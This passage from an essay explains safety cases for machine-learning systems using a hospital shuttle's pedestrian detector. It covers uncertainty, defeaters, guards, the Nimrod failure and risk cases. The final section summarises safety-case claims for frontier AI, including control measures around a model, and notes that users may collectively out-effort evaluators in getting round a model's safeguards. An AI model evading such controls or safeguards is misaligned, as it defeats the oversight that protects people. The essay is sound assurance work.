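Combining the repairs gives the case some margin. Suppose the hospital suspends the service in glare, and the scanner catches half of the detector's misses in other weather. The total is then 0.2% × 50% × 5% = 0.005%. Even if one in a hundred encounters in glare still happens and the scanner fails there only when the detector does, the total is about 0.007%. A reviewer could accept this part of the case once the engineers had measured the scanner and the supervisor.

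### Expressing confidence in the argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines where doubt enters such arguments. It uses a method that separates the safety argument from a second argument about how far to believe it. The second argument covers the context, the evidence and the inference from one to the next. For each, engineers give their reasons for confidence, state the remaining doubts and explain why those doubts are small enough to accept. For the shuttle, the doubts concern the mix of weather (context), the 37 misses (evidence) and multiplying the detector's miss rate by the supervisor's 5% (inference).

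Burton and Herd also adopt Sheila Dow's four-level hierarchy of uncertainty, which explains why more data reduces some doubts but not others.

| Level | Example on the shuttle | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance | Whether the detector misses the next person, even if its miss rate is known | Changing the detector, not studying it |
| 2. Imprecise estimates | The true miss rate behind 37 misses in 20,000 encounters | More encounters of the same kind |
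| 3. Incomplete evidence | Too few images of low sun on snow | Different encounters |
| 4. Unknown structure | Conditions that nobody has thought of, such as foil blankets | Judgement and experience in service, in part |

A 95% confidence interval covers only the second level, so an engineer who reports one may not have addressed the doubts that matter most.

Some researchers would give the whole argument a confidence score, using Bayesian probability or related methods. Burton and Herd object that the inputs to such a score are themselves uncertain and subjective. The score also depends on how the inputs are combined. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and experts are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. But depending on how the doubts are related, it could be anything from 50% to 95%, so reporting only the 60% would overstate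 how precisely the chance is known.

Probabilities are more useful in a model of the system than as a score for the argument. The Bayesian network that Arshadizadeh and colleagues built for a convoy includes an unreliable sign reader as one of several causes of danger, so it can help distinguish a misread sign from a faulty sensor. A small network for the shuttle would have arrows from glare to the detector's misses and to the supervisor's. If supervisors miss 40% of people in glare and 5% in other weather, they miss 12% overall in winter. Multiplying that by the detector's 1.16% miss rate gives a 0.14% chance that both miss a person, but the network gives 0.41% because it accounts for both missing more people in glare.

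A reviewer should check how the engineers implemented such a model. In the convoy paper, the formula rejects an image if any one of the three colour channels differs from the training data, but according to one sentence, all three must differ. If the channels' false alarms were independent, requiring all three to differ would reject only one familiar image in a million, while the formula would reject about 3%.

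Engineers can also record their doubts explicitly as "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, a piece of evidence unsound or an inference invalid. For the shuttle, "winter has twenty times as much glare as the test" casts doubt on the detector claim, "the testers filmed most of the snow on one afternoon" on the evidence, and "glare may dazzle the supervisor too" on the multiplication. The engineers must answer each defeater or leave it open where a reviewer can see it. One proposal is to measure confidence by the number of defeaters that engineers have eliminated, but eliminating nine out of ten does not justify 90% confidence, because the remaining one may be a serious problem such as the glare.

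For the shuttle, defeaters are the best starting point, because somebody has to suspect that glare affects both the detector and the supervisor before anyone thinks of drawing those arrows in a network. The network then shows how much the problem matters. Bloomfield and Rushby set the demanding standard that a finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no credible new doubt would overturn its main claim.

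### Guarding the model or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think testing a learned component can give very high confidence. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. A commercial aircraft needs a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

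Aircraft engineers can do without such tests because they understand the design. If examining it makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults, then n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. They can start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to support the prediction for the next. By the same reasoning, 30 days without a failure would support a prediction of 300 more for a shuttle with a well-understood design, but only even odds of another 30 for one that engineers cannot examine this way. Bloomfield and Rushby put learned components in the second group because their workings are opaque. Both predictions also assume that the future resembles the past, so 30 days without a failure in July would be weak evidence about January.

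They therefore recommend the dependability perspective, their term for placing little or no trust in the learned component and relying on layers of guards instead. They use "trustworthiness perspective" for seeking confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. AMLAS is closer to the trustworthiness perspective, although it starts from the system's safety requirements.

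The choice determines how the detector's miss rate affects the safety claim. If the claim depends on the detector, a rise in the miss rate from 0.185% to 1.16% invalidates it. If the claim depends on a reliable guard instead, it still holds after the shift, and the only effect is that the guard has to act about twice a day instead of once every three days, which is a nuisance for passengers.

Such a guard is difficult to build. The shuttle's scanner misses 2% of people in glare on snow, so it cannot meet a limit of 0.01% there by itself. Because conventional guards have such limitations, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both perspectives are necessary. They suggest dividing the domain into smaller ones, each with a guard suited to it. For example, the shuttle could have one guard for the open road and another for driving slowly through the ambulance entrance, and its position on the map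 could determine which is active.

For the shuttle, the dependability view is the better basis for the strongest claim, because engineers can analyse a scanner and a brake more thoroughly than a neural network. But a scanner's failure rate also changes with conditions, as the snowbank shows, so a system with a guard still needs testing for distributional shift.

### Why a safety case can mislead

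On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but it had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review of 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and that producing the case had become a paperwork exercise.

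In a 2011 paper on certification, Leveson argued that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts look for ways the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* also lists confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on constructing good arguments, reliance on the surrounding regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty.

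One answer is to have somebody argue against the safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and rename them risk cases. A new name will not help if the team arguing against the system lacks time, access to the data or a reason to win. At the hospital, that team should report to somebody who does not depend on the shuttle's opening date.

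The lack of evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is harder to answer. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed the regulator and other rules, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change was responsible. This explains why good evidence is scarce, but it does not show that safety cases work. The shuttle example gives a more modest reason for writing a safety case, which is that it exposes assumptions. A reviewer who saw only the test report would find 0.185% and a pass, whereas the case also shows that the conclusion depends on an untested 5%. Safety cases are therefore worth requiring, but a regulator should not relax other controls because a developer has written one.

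### General-purpose AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that frontier AI developers now use safety cases in their safety policies. The method is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to the shuttle. The shuttle's domain takes one sentence to describe, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer never considered. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the model's hazards depend on those uses, so engineers cannot list the hazards in advance. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that there is often no agreed correct answer to test against.

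Developers have responded by making different kinds of claim. Clymer and colleagues describe four: that the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it behaves well even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first depends least on a description of the domain, because it covers any realistic setting. To support it, a team of testers lists ways to cause a catastrophe, designs tasks that each one would require, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on them. The argument still depends on the testers having thought of the strategies that matter.

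The third claim is directly exposed to distributional shift. Clymer and colleagues give the example of users who together put more effort into getting round a model's safeguards than its evaluators did. If 100 testers spend 40 hours each, they spend 4,000 hours in total, while a million users who each try for ten minutes spend about 167,000 hours.

Another option is to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues include claims that a system is no worse than the existing process, which may never have had a safety assessment of its own. Such a claim can be true while total harm increases. Suppose nurses answer 1,000 questions about medicines a month and get 5% wrong, which is 50 mistakes. A chatbot that gets only 4% wrong but answers 10,000 questions a month makes 400. The comparison therefore needs to include how much people will use the system and what they would have done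 without it.

The traditional method works best for a specific application built on a general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that helps evaluate tenders, and its owner can describe the system's users, inputs and possible harms. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a narrow purpose lets the owner block hazardous functions. A medical adviser, for instance, doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons. However, the owner may not control the underlying model. If the supplier updates it without notice, the safety case describes a system that is no longer in use, so the owner needs a contract that fixes the model version or requires enough warning to repeat the tests.
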